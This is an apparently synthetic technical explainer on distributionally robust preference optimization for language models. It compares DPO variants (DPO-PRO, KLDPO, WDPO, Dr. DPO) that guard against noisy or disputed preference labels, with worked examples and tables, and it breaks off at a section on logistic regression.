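# Distributionally robust preference optimization with uncertainty only in the preference labels

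## What is preference optimization, and which parts of its data can be wrong?

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from comparisons. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better. Training then makes responses like the better one more likely. Developers use it to teach behavior that is hard to write down as rules, such as what tone to use or when to refuse a request.

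The comparisons contain mistakes. Some researchers guard against them with distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case within a range of plausible data distributions. A narrower version keeps the prompts and responses as they are and treats only the preference labels as uncertain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method, DPO-PRO, which modifies the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used training method.

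### One comparison and its loss

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how annotators disagree over response length with an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. The prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

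Here the long response is the first and the short one is the second. The preference label records which response the annotator judged better. A hard label names one winner, so if seven in ten people would choose the long response, a dataset with a single annotator would most likely record "first". A soft label q is the estimated probability that the first response is preferred, which is 0.7 in this case. Developers can estimate q by averaging several votes, for example.

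To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden quality score, its reward r, and the chance that the first response wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(first wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labels, then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model (the model before preference training). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r/β), where π₀ is the reference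 model, x the prompt, y the response and β the strength of the penalty. Solving this for r gives β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the margin:

m = β·[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))].

The margin m measures how much more the model in training favours the first response over the second than the reference model does. Training starts from the reference model, so m starts at zero. The quantity σ(m) serves as the model's estimate of the probability that the first response is preferred.

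If the hard label marks the first response as preferred, the DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + exp(−m)). This loss is 0.69 when training begins, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a weight of 1 − σ(m), so the pairs the model orders wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the model to produce degenerate text.

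The loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero. No finite margin is large enough.

A soft label changes that. The loss becomes an average of the two possible hard-label losses:

q·log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − q)·log(1 + exp(m)).

The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − q. It is negative when the model's estimate σ(m) is below the label q and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum where σ(m) = q, at the target margin m = log(q/(1 − q)). For the necklace pair, the target margin is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss is 0.61 there and 1.51 at a margin of 5, so overconfidence now increases the loss. The target margin is 2.2 for a label of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, and it goes to infinity as q approaches 1.

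Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one of two responses always wins in the data, the infinite target leads the optimal model to give the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty that should hold the model near its starting point then has no effect on the optimum. Small samples often look unanimous. When the true preference is 0.8, three independent annotators all choose the favourite about half the time. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the same mechanism as a source of overconfidence and overfitting.

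In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training early and one network has to fit all the pairs. Hard labels also do no harm when each pair has enough of them. If the necklace pair appeared ten times, with seven labels one way and three the other, the average of the hard-label losses would equal the soft-label loss. But most datasets have only one label or a handful per pair.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a drawback of soft labels. A label of 0.5 means that either response is acceptable, but the soft-label loss pulls the margin back to zero. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the model trained with the soft-label loss reproduced the training distribution accurately, but its most probable action had low reward, while plain DPO put probability on high-reward actions. A method that makes the model more cautious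 about labels can match them better and still produce worse text.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also has limits, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two. First, people's preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Second, pairwise votes are not enough to identify different types of annotator. A q of 0.7 for the long necklace answer could mean that 70% of people always want detail, or that everyone wants it 70% of the time.

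### Three sources of error

Kim and colleagues write the distribution behind a preference dataset as a product of three factors. Somebody draws a prompt x from a prompt distribution. A model generates two responses to it. An annotator then compares them, and the label c comes from a preference distribution that depends on the prompt and both responses:

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂).

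Each factor can be wrong while the other two are right.

Prompts go out of date as people change what they ask language models to do. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that people once asked for short code snippets and later for help with complex debugging, which involves much longer answers. An earlier dataset from the same series left out code and multilingual prompts. The average context before the final response grew from 711 characters in that dataset to 2,638 in the new one. A model trained on the older prompts may have learned correct preferences about questions that fewer people now ask.

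The responses may come from weak models. Wang and colleagues criticize two early public datasets, HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, for drawing on a small range of models that were poor by the standards of 2025. The label on a pair of weak responses can still be accurate. If both answers to the necklace question rambled, an annotator could still say which rambled less, but that label would give little information about how to choose between two good answers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses film reviews to distinguish a bad data point, such as a review full of meaningless chatter, from a bad label, which ranks a good review below a worse one.

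Labels go wrong in more ways, several of which researchers have measured. The simplest is that annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. In the samples of disagreements they read, the main causes were taste and unclear prompts. Verbosity alone played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. So most of this disagreement is a real division of opinion. A soft label of 0.7 would record it correctly, but converting that to a hard label introduces an error.

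Published agreement figures can hide how divided annotators are. Zhang and colleagues calculate a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.389 on HelpSteer2 with all annotations kept, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the preference version of that dataset, which keeps only the three annotations per pair that agreed best and excludes pairs that still had large disagreement. This filtering clearly raises the figure, but it may not explain the whole gap because the two versions also used different rating scales.

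The same person can also give different answers on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses to their own past queries and repeated 75 of the judgments three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first rated the response "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Fatigue, a change of mood, or two responses of nearly equal merit could explain the inconsistency, and the test does not distinguish between these causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one annotator, rating answers to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored the same response at both 87 and 54.

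In many datasets, a judge model labels the pairs instead of people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, shuffling the order of the responses. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, and the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs. One judge favoured whichever response came first. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so verdicts on ordinary data should be more consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that the comparisons that account for most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking models. When two answers are equally good, unstable verdicts are roughly what a soft label near 0.5 should express.

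Systematic bias in the labels is a more serious problem, because averaging more labels from the same source does not remove it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge model with access to the user's stored memories matched the user's choice in 59.6% of the pairs where that user had a clear preference, and it chose personalised responses substantially more often than users did. Safety labels have a similar problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on the safety dataset BeaverTails and found that each pair gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples.

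### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the collected data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the data, called the ambiguity set. Wu and colleagues describe this as a contest in which an adversary picks the distribution from the set that makes a given model's loss largest, and training looks for the model that does best against that choice. The radius ρ sets the size of the ambiguity set by limiting how far its distributions can be from the data. With a radius of zero, DRO is the same as ordinary training. A very large radius makes the model prepare for data that will never occur.

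Four definitions of "distance" are in common use. They involve heavy mathematics for distributions over whole conversations, but they are easy for a label with two outcomes, because the distribution is a single number and the ambiguity set is an interval around q. For example, an adversary might move the necklace label from q = 0.7 to p = 0.6.

Total variation is the absolute difference between the probabilities, here 0.10, which means that ten votes in a hundred change sides. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) relates this distance to an older model of contaminated data, in which a fixed fraction of the records comes from another, arbitrary source.

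The chi-squared distance is the squared difference between p and q divided by the variance of the label, (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Here it equals 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. Kim and colleagues use this distance in DPO-PRO.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which equals 0.023 here. It is not symmetric, so exchanging p and q gives a different value, 0.022.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, given a weight for each possible move. With two labels, the only possible move is a flip, so the distance is the weight of a flip times the 0.10 of probability moved. With a weight of 1, it equals total variation. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance with such a flip weight for its label uncertainty.

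The distances differ more when the label is nearly certain:

| Distance | q from 0.70 to 0.60 | q from 0.95 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | 0.048 | 0.211 |
| KL divergence | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Wasserstein, price 1 per flip | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A radius can therefore be interpreted only if we know which distance it uses. With a chi-squared radius of 0.048, the adversary can lower a label of 0.70 to 0.60, but a label of 0.95 only to about 0.90. For a hard label of 0 or 1, the chi-squared and KL intervals contain only the label itself, because every other value is infinitely far away. Total variation still permits a move from 1 to 0.9. The choice of distance therefore determines whether a robust method allows for less error in confident labels than in others, or the same amount.

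Small changes in q matter in training. Lowering q from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the target margin for the necklace pair by more than half, to 0.41.

An adversary that can change the whole distribution could leave the necklace label alone and give more weight to debugging prompts, or to pairs with two weak responses, wherever the model's loss is highest. Kim and colleagues argue against allowing this. They reason that developers control how they collect prompts and generate responses, and that more data reduces the uncertainty there, while human disagreement persists however much data one collects. The shift towards code and other languages that Wang and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt this argument, because developers could not have anticipated it by collecting more prompts of the old kind. Jian and Yang take a middle course by letting their adversary change the mix of user groups, the prompts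 and the labels, each within its own radius, but not the responses.

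## How do methods guard against errors in the whole data distribution?

Whole-distribution robustness lets the adversary alter prompts, responses and labels together. Training solves

min over θ of max over P of E_P[ℓ],

where ℓ is the DPO loss of the model θ on one comparison, and P can be any joint distribution within the radius ρ. The inner maximum is hard to compute. Developers have no samples from the distributions the adversary might choose, and they cannot search through every possible conversation. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that need only the comparisons already in the dataset.

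The adversary's options depend on the distance. A KL adversary can only change how much each recorded comparison counts, because any distribution that includes comparisons missing from the data is infinitely far away. It cannot flip a label on the necklace pair. But if the pair had ten labels, split seven to three, it could give the three more weight, which has the same effect as lowering q. Kim and colleagues object that whole-distribution methods let the adversary put weight on highly unlikely prompts and responses. Under KL these can only be rare examples from the dataset, whereas a Wasserstein distance also allows new ones.

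### KLDPO: more weight for high-loss pairs

Suppose a dataset has two comparisons. The model gives the recorded winner a probability of 82% on the easy pair, so the loss is 0.2, and 14% on the hard pair, so the loss is 2.0. Ordinary training weights the pairs equally, which gives an average loss of 1.1. A KL adversary raises the average by moving weight to the hard pair. The increase is largest when each weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is the pair's loss and λ is a positive number that shrinks as the radius grows. With λ = 1, the easy pair gets a weight of 0.14 and the hard pair 0.86.

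Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use this result in a method called KLDPO. Their concern is that users in different regions or groups may want different things from the people who labelled the data. Under mild conditions, the worst-case loss has an exact form:

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ·log E[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The best λ changes whenever the losses change, so exact training would have to recompute it at every step. KLDPO instead uses a fixed temperature τ and computes weights proportional to exp((ℓ − average ℓ)/τ) within each training batch.

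When the temperature is fixed, the radius varies with the losses. In the two-pair example, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a KL radius of 0.28. If training halves both losses, to 0.1 and 1.0, the weights become 0.29 and 0.71 and the radius falls to 0.09. As the losses move closer together, the method guards only against smaller shifts. The experiments with Llama models used much lower temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a pair gets 55 times the weight of another pair whose loss is 0.02 lower.

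### Robust DPO with total variation

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want models to keep working when the prompts differ from those in training, but their ambiguity set contains distributions over whole comparisons. They use total variation, which limits how much probability the adversary can move but not where it goes. The adversary therefore maximizes the expected loss by moving probability from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of ten pairs with a radius of 0.2, the two lowest-loss pairs lose all their weight, and the weight of the highest-loss pair rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With a radius of 1, the highest-loss pair gets all the weight.

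The loss for a batch is

max over w of Σ wᵢℓᵢ, subject to ½·Σ|wᵢ − 1/n| ≤ ρ,

where n is the batch size and the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. Mandal and colleagues solve this with standard optimization software. The answer is exact for the batch, but the worst case in a batch can differ from the worst case in the dataset, for example because a rare kind of prompt is missing from it. They prove that this gap shrinks as batches grow. Their proof that training reaches the best robust model assumes a log-linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network.

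### WDPO: changing the comparisons themselves

A Wasserstein adversary can replace a recorded comparison with a similar one and pays for the distance between them. The exact worst-case loss is

min over η ≥ 0 of ηρᵖ + E[max over z′ of ℓ(z′) − η·d(z, z′)ᵖ],

where z is the recorded comparison, z′ its replacement, d the distance between them, p the order of the Wasserstein distance and η the price of moving. The inner maximum asks for the most damaging replacement of every record, which is not practical for text.

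Xu and colleagues approximate it in a method called WDPO. For p = 2, they use a known result that the worst-case loss is close to

average ℓ + ρ·√(average ‖∇ℓ‖²),

where ∇ℓ measures how quickly the loss changes as the comparison changes. The approximation holds for large datasets, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. A model whose loss jumps when a comparison changes slightly pays a penalty.

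Xu and colleagues make two more approximations. They can't take a gradient with respect to words, which are discrete, so they take it with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input text. They also drop the square root, because each processor handles too few comparisons at once to estimate the average inside the root reliably. They justify this with the inequality √x < x, which is true only when x is above 1. If the average squared gradient is below 1, the simplified penalty is weaker than the original.

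The exact WDPO objective covers errors in preference labels, but the version used in the experiments protects only against small changes in the text. Its penalty uses embeddings, and a preference label has no embedding, so the penalty has no term for a flipped label.

### What these methods achieved

Xu and colleagues tested both their methods on simulated changes in preference. In the simplest test, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on labels from an automatic scorer that gave fear a weight of 0.9 and anger 0.1. They then evaluated the model with increasing weight on anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training labels, but its performance fell sharply as the weight on anger increased. KLDPO and WDPO were steadier and overtook it. KLDPO's steadier performance fits how the method works, because a model that has learned to favour fear will have high losses on the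 few pairs where the anger score determined the label, and KLDPO gives those pairs more weight.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities. They trained on equal mixtures of two qualities and evaluated on five measures, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for each of three training mixtures.

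They also ran general benchmarks. For each prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the training pair. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO with a temperature of 0.01 raised the score for following explicit instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score for hard mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22. The score for multi-step reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36, and scores on three other benchmarks rose by 0.01 to 0.04. The results at this model size leave out WDPO, which needs an additional gradient computation.

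KLDPO's advantage in mathematics probably comes more from DPO doing badly than from KLDPO doing well. DPO probably damaged the eight-billion-parameter model, which scored lower on mathematics after DPO than the one-billion-parameter model, which got 0.08. The comparison has no scores for the models before preference training, so it can't show whether KLDPO improved the larger model or just did less harm. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the gain in instruction following, because DPO scored 0.48 on the one-billion-parameter model after two, four and six passes through the data, while KLDPO reached 0.56. None of these results have error bars.

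Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter Google model, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They evaluated it on held-out data from the same source and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
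| Robust, radius 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Robust, radius 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Robust, radius 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The largest gains were 3.3 points on MT Bench, at a radius of 0.4, and 1.4 points on HHH Alignment, at a radius of 0.8. A developer who does not know what prompts to expect could not have chosen between these radii from the results. On Unified-Feedback, accuracy rose all the way to a radius of 1.0, where each batch reduces to its hardest pair. This is surprising because a method that prepares for other distributions should usually lose some accuracy on data like its own training set. Mandal and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work with little tuning, so plain DPO may have learned too slowly, and concentrating on hard pairs may have sped it up, which would be useful but would not be robustness.

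They applied the same weighting to a separate reward model. At a radius of 0.2, its accuracy on reasoning comparisons rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The average over all categories rose slightly, from 72.3% to 72.9%. At a radius of 0.4, the average dropped to 61.0%.

### Dr. DPO: less weight for high-loss pairs

Wu and colleagues also use KL divergence over the whole dataset, in a method called Dr. DPO. Their objective, though, is to maximise the expected log-likelihood over nearby distributions. Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so this maximum selects the distribution on which the model does best. The resulting loss is

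−β′·log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

where β′ plays the same role as λ above, and a very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. Each pair gets a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), which falls as its loss rises. The worst-case version would be β′·log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], with both minus signs removed.

The difference is large even for two pairs. The last column below shows how strongly the hard pair pulls on the model's margins compared with the easy pair, accounting for the stronger pull DPO already gives to pairs the model orders wrongly.

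| Loss, with β′ = 1 | Weight of easy pair (ℓ = 0.2) | Weight of hard pair (ℓ = 2.0) | Value of the loss | Pull of hard pair relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 4.8 |
| Worst case | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 29 |
| Dr. DPO as published | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.8 |

A worst-case loss cannot be lower than the average loss, because the ambiguity set includes the original data. The published Dr. DPO loss is 0.74, well below the average of 1.10, so it must describe a favourable case.

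The pseudocode in the paper has the same signs, and Wu and colleagues say they want to reduce the influence of incorrect pairs, so this does not look like a misprint in one formula. They give an example with a log-likelihood of −0.1 for a correct pair and −1.0 for a flipped one. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, and the total log-likelihood improves from −1.1 to −0.2. They call these weights reasonable, which is true if the second label is wrong, but they also call them a worst-case distribution, which is incorrect. In their appendix's derivation, the penalty on distance has the sign for a minimum over distributions, but the solution is the one for a maximum.

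The sign also affects the theoretical guarantee. Wu and colleagues state a theorem that the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error. However, their proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. It therefore shows how well the model could do at best and doesn't rule out a high loss.

### When is a high loss a mistake?

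The right weighting depends on why the hard pair has a high loss. If the annotator clicked on the wrong response, worst-case training devotes almost the whole update to learning the mistake, while Dr. DPO cuts the mistake's share of the update to a little under half, from more than four-fifths in ordinary DPO. But the hard pair could also be a correct label on a debugging prompt in a dataset full of short questions. Worst-case weights then help the model learn something it lacks, and Dr. DPO slows that learning. The loss is 2.0 in both cases, so no rule based only on the loss can distinguish them.

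Researchers already knew that DRO was sensitive to outliers, and Wu and colleagues cite *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) as a paper that addresses the problem. The problem can be severe for preference labels. With β′ = 1, worst-case KL training minimises the average of exp(−m), because exp(ℓ) = 1 + exp(−m) when the label marks the first response as preferred. A mislabelled pair with a margin of −5 contributes a term of 148 to that average, while its ordinary DPO loss is 5.0. The published Dr. DPO loss is lowest when the average of 1 − σ(m) is lowest. The same pair contributes a term of 0.99 to that average, and no pair can contribute more than 1.

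This also explains why Dr. DPO can tolerate random label flips. If a fraction ε of the labels flips at random, the average of 1 − σ(m) becomes ε plus (1 − 2ε) times its value on the clean data. With 40% of labels flipped, the differences between models shrink to a fifth, but the best model stays the same. The argument is exact for the full dataset and approximate for training in batches. It fails if errors depend on the content, as when annotators systematically favour longer answers.

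Tolerating flipped labels is a drawback when people really disagree. If seven of ten annotators prefer the long necklace answer, the published loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it favors making the model as confident as possible despite the three dissenters. Worst-case KL training with λ = 1 has a target margin of 0.42 for the same votes, half that of ordinary DPO, so the two signs push confidence in opposite directions.

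### How well does Dr. DPO work?

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO against random flips, the kind of error it suits best. They trained the open 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on the Anthropic HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues and flipped up to 40% of the training labels. With no added flips, DPO ordered 63.6% of the test pairs correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% flipped, the figures were 55.2% and 58.8%. Dr. DPO was more accurate at every noise level, but its accuracy fell almost as fast as DPO's.

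They also had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 49.0% of these comparisons and Dr. DPO won 61.7%, a much larger gap than in accuracy. But Dr. DPO won only 56.7% with no added flips, so its responses apparently improved when the labels got worse. A second GPT-4 evaluation in their appendix showed the same pattern, with Dr. DPO winning 53.6% on the original labels and 56.7% on the flipped ones. Tolerance of noise cannot explain this improvement. The accuracy results deserve more weight because they come from fixed test pairs and do not depend on GPT-4's judgments.

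Wu and colleagues also argue that plain DPO already guards against poor responses, through its penalty for drifting from the reference model. They treat the permitted drift as a robustness radius, which grows as the penalty strength β falls. In a test on film reviews, they trained the reference model entirely on low-quality text, and DPO then did better with β = 0.01 than with 0.1. This supports giving a model more freedom to move away from a bad starting point. But here, too, the optimization is over the best case, because training seeks the highest reward near the reference model and no adversary tries to lower it.

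The two signs complicate comparisons with later work. In the appendix to the DPO-PRO paper, Kim and colleagues describe Dr. DPO with the worst-case formula, β′·log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], which has the opposite sign from the one Wu and colleagues published. They do not state which version they ran as a baseline, so it is unclear whether they compared DPO-PRO with a method that amplifies suspicious labels or one that discounts them.

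## How is the worst case computed when only the labels are uncertain?

When only the labels are uncertain, the adversary can change only the probability that the first response in each pair wins. The inner maximum, which is hard to compute when the adversary can change the whole distribution, then has a solution short enough to derive by hand.

Kim and colleagues start from a soft label q for each pair and let the adversary pick any probability p within a chi-squared distance ρ of it. The training problem is

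min over θ of E[max over p of p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₂],

where E is the average over the pairs in the dataset, ℓ₁ is the DPO loss if the first response wins and ℓ₂ is the loss if the second wins. In KLDPO and WDPO the maximum is outside the average, so the adversary chooses one distribution for the whole dataset. In DPO-PRO it is inside, and the adversary solves a separate problem for each pair.

### The worst label for one pair

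The chi-squared limit is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ. Multiplying by q(1 − q) and taking the square root turns it into a limit on how far the label can move:

|p − q| ≤ √(ρq(1 − q)).

For the necklace pair, with q = 0.7 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can shift the probability by at most √(0.1 × 0.21), or about 0.145, so it can choose any value between 0.555 and 0.845.

The expected loss p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₂ is a straight line in p with slope ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, so its maximum is at one end of the interval. If the model favours the first response, ℓ₁ is the smaller loss and the adversary lowers p as far as it can. If the model favours the second response, the adversary raises p. Either way, it moves the label against the model's current preference, even when that preference is correct. The worst-case probability is

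p̂ = max(0, q − √(ρq(1 − q))) when m > 0,

p̂ = min(1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))) when m < 0.

The maximum and minimum keep p̂ between 0 and 1, and they rarely matter at small radii. With ρ = 0.1, the lower limit takes effect only when q is below 0.09 and the model still favours the first response, so the model's preference must contradict a confident label.

### A penalty on the margin

The formula becomes simpler still because the two losses are closely related. The first is ℓ₁ = log(1 + exp(−m)) and the second is ℓ₂ = log(1 + exp(m)). Taking a factor of exp(m) out of the second logarithm gives

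ℓ₂ = log(exp(m)·(exp(−m) + 1)) = m + ℓ₁.

The two losses differ by exactly the margin. The expected loss for any probability p is therefore ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·m, and moving the label by an amount c against the model adds c·|m|. So the robust loss on a pair is

ordinary soft-label loss + c·|m|, with c = √(ρq(1 − q)) before clipping.

At a margin of 1, the necklace pair has a loss ℓ₁ of 0.313. With the original label, the expected loss is 0.313 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.613. The adversary lowers the label to 0.555, which raises the expected loss to 0.313 + 0.445 × 1 = 0.758. The increase of 0.145 equals c because the margin is 1.

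| Margin | Worst-case probability | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.845 | 1.013 | 0.145 | 1.158 |
| 0 | any in the interval | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.613 | 0.145 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.555 | 0.949 | 0.435 | 1.383 |

A margin of 1 gives a lower ordinary loss than a margin of 0 but a higher robust loss, so the target margin is closer to zero under the robust loss.

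Kim and colleagues describe the penalty as the product of a coefficient c, which measures how uncertain the label is, and |m|, which measures how confident the model is. The penalty is large only when the label is uncertain and the model is confident.

The penalty, however, makes training more cautious only once the model favours the same response as the label. The slope of the robust loss is σ(m) − q + c when the margin is positive and σ(m) − q − c when it is negative, so the penalty always pulls the margin towards zero. If the model ranks the necklace pair wrongly, with a margin of −1, the ordinary loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.431 and the robust loss with a strength of 0.576, so DPO-PRO corrects the mistake faster than DPO does.

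### How the choice of distance changes the penalty

The identity ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + m holds for any ambiguity set. Any rule that gives each label its own interval produces a penalty of the form c·|m|, and the choice of distance affects only c.

With KL divergence, the worst-case probability has no closed form, so Kim and colleagues propose solving numerically for the p whose KL divergence from q equals ρ. The equation usually has one solution on each side of q, and the sign of the margin determines which one to use. A simple method such as bisection, which repeatedly halves the range containing the solution, finds it quickly. When ρ is larger than log(1/q), the equation has no solution above q, and the worst case on that side is 1. Unlike a chi-squared interval, the KL interval is slightly asymmetric. With a KL radius of 0.047, the adversary can lower a label of 0.7 by 0.145 but raise it by only 0.132.

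With total variation, the limit is |p − q| ≤ ρ, so c = ρ for every pair before clipping. A Wasserstein distance with a flip weight of 1 gives the same result, and a flip weight of 2 halves c. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) derive the penalty ρ·|m| in this way for training in which the model generates new responses as it learns. They avoid clipping by assuming that every label probability is more than ρ away from both 0 and 1, which rules out hard labels.

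Jian and Yang start from hard labels instead. In their data the first response is always the recorded winner, so q = 1, and the adversary may flip the label with a probability of up to ρ. If the model agrees with the label, the adversary uses its full allowance. If the model disagrees, the adversary would like to raise the label above 1, which is impossible, so it does nothing. The robust loss is

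log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ·max(m, 0).

This loss equals the plain DPO loss for negative margins and the soft-label loss with q = 1 − ρ for positive margins. The method therefore treats a hard label as certain until the model's ranking matches it, and as slightly uncertain afterwards.

The next table compares the coefficient c when the model favours the first response. The radii are set so that all three distances give the same penalty at q = 0.7.

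| Soft label q | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | KL, ρ = 0.047 | Total variation, ρ = 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |

### What it means for the penalty to vanish

The chi-squared coefficient, √(q(1 − q)), is the standard deviation of a single vote, so it shrinks as the label q approaches 0 or 1. When people nearly always agree, votes vary little and the adversary can change the label only slightly. If q is the average of n independent votes, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), which equals the chi-squared limit for a radius of 1/n. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets the adversary move the label by up to one standard error of an average of ten votes.

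The chi-squared adversary suits random disagreement between annotators. If the label records that 99% of people prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one, this adversary can raise the share who disagree from 1% to about 4%, and the model can remain confident. The total-variation adversary can raise that share to 15.5%, which would make the model less confident on a question that has a clear answer.

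The chi-squared penalty gives little protection when the label is confident and wrong. A judge model that always prefers longer responses may return labels close to 0 or 1 on pairs where length is the main difference, and DPO-PRO would train on them with little change. Small, unanimous samples cause a similar problem. If nine in ten people prefer the first response but every vote collected favors it, the estimated label is 1 and the penalty is zero, although the true value is 0.9.

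For pairs that have only a hard label, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues present this as a convenience, since one formula applies the penalty to soft labels and treats hard labels as true. But it also means the method adds no protection on a dataset with one vote per pair, where individual labels are least reliable. They suggest that developers who want protection there replace a hard label of 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, c is 0.069 for every pair the model orders correctly, and clipping reduces it to 0.05 for pairs the model orders wrongly. The penalty then no longer reflects whether a pair is clear or doubtful, and it works much like total variation with a small fixed radius.

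Total variation fits a different kind of error, in which some fraction of the labels is wrong however clear the answer is, as when annotators click the wrong button. Someone who does not know which kind of error dominates still has to assume something about where the mistakes are, because every choice of distance involves such an assumption.

### An earlier version in logistic regression

A penalty for uncertain labels appeared in statistics before DPO. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether an email is spam, from a weighted sum of numerical features. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, with the weighted sum in place of the margin.

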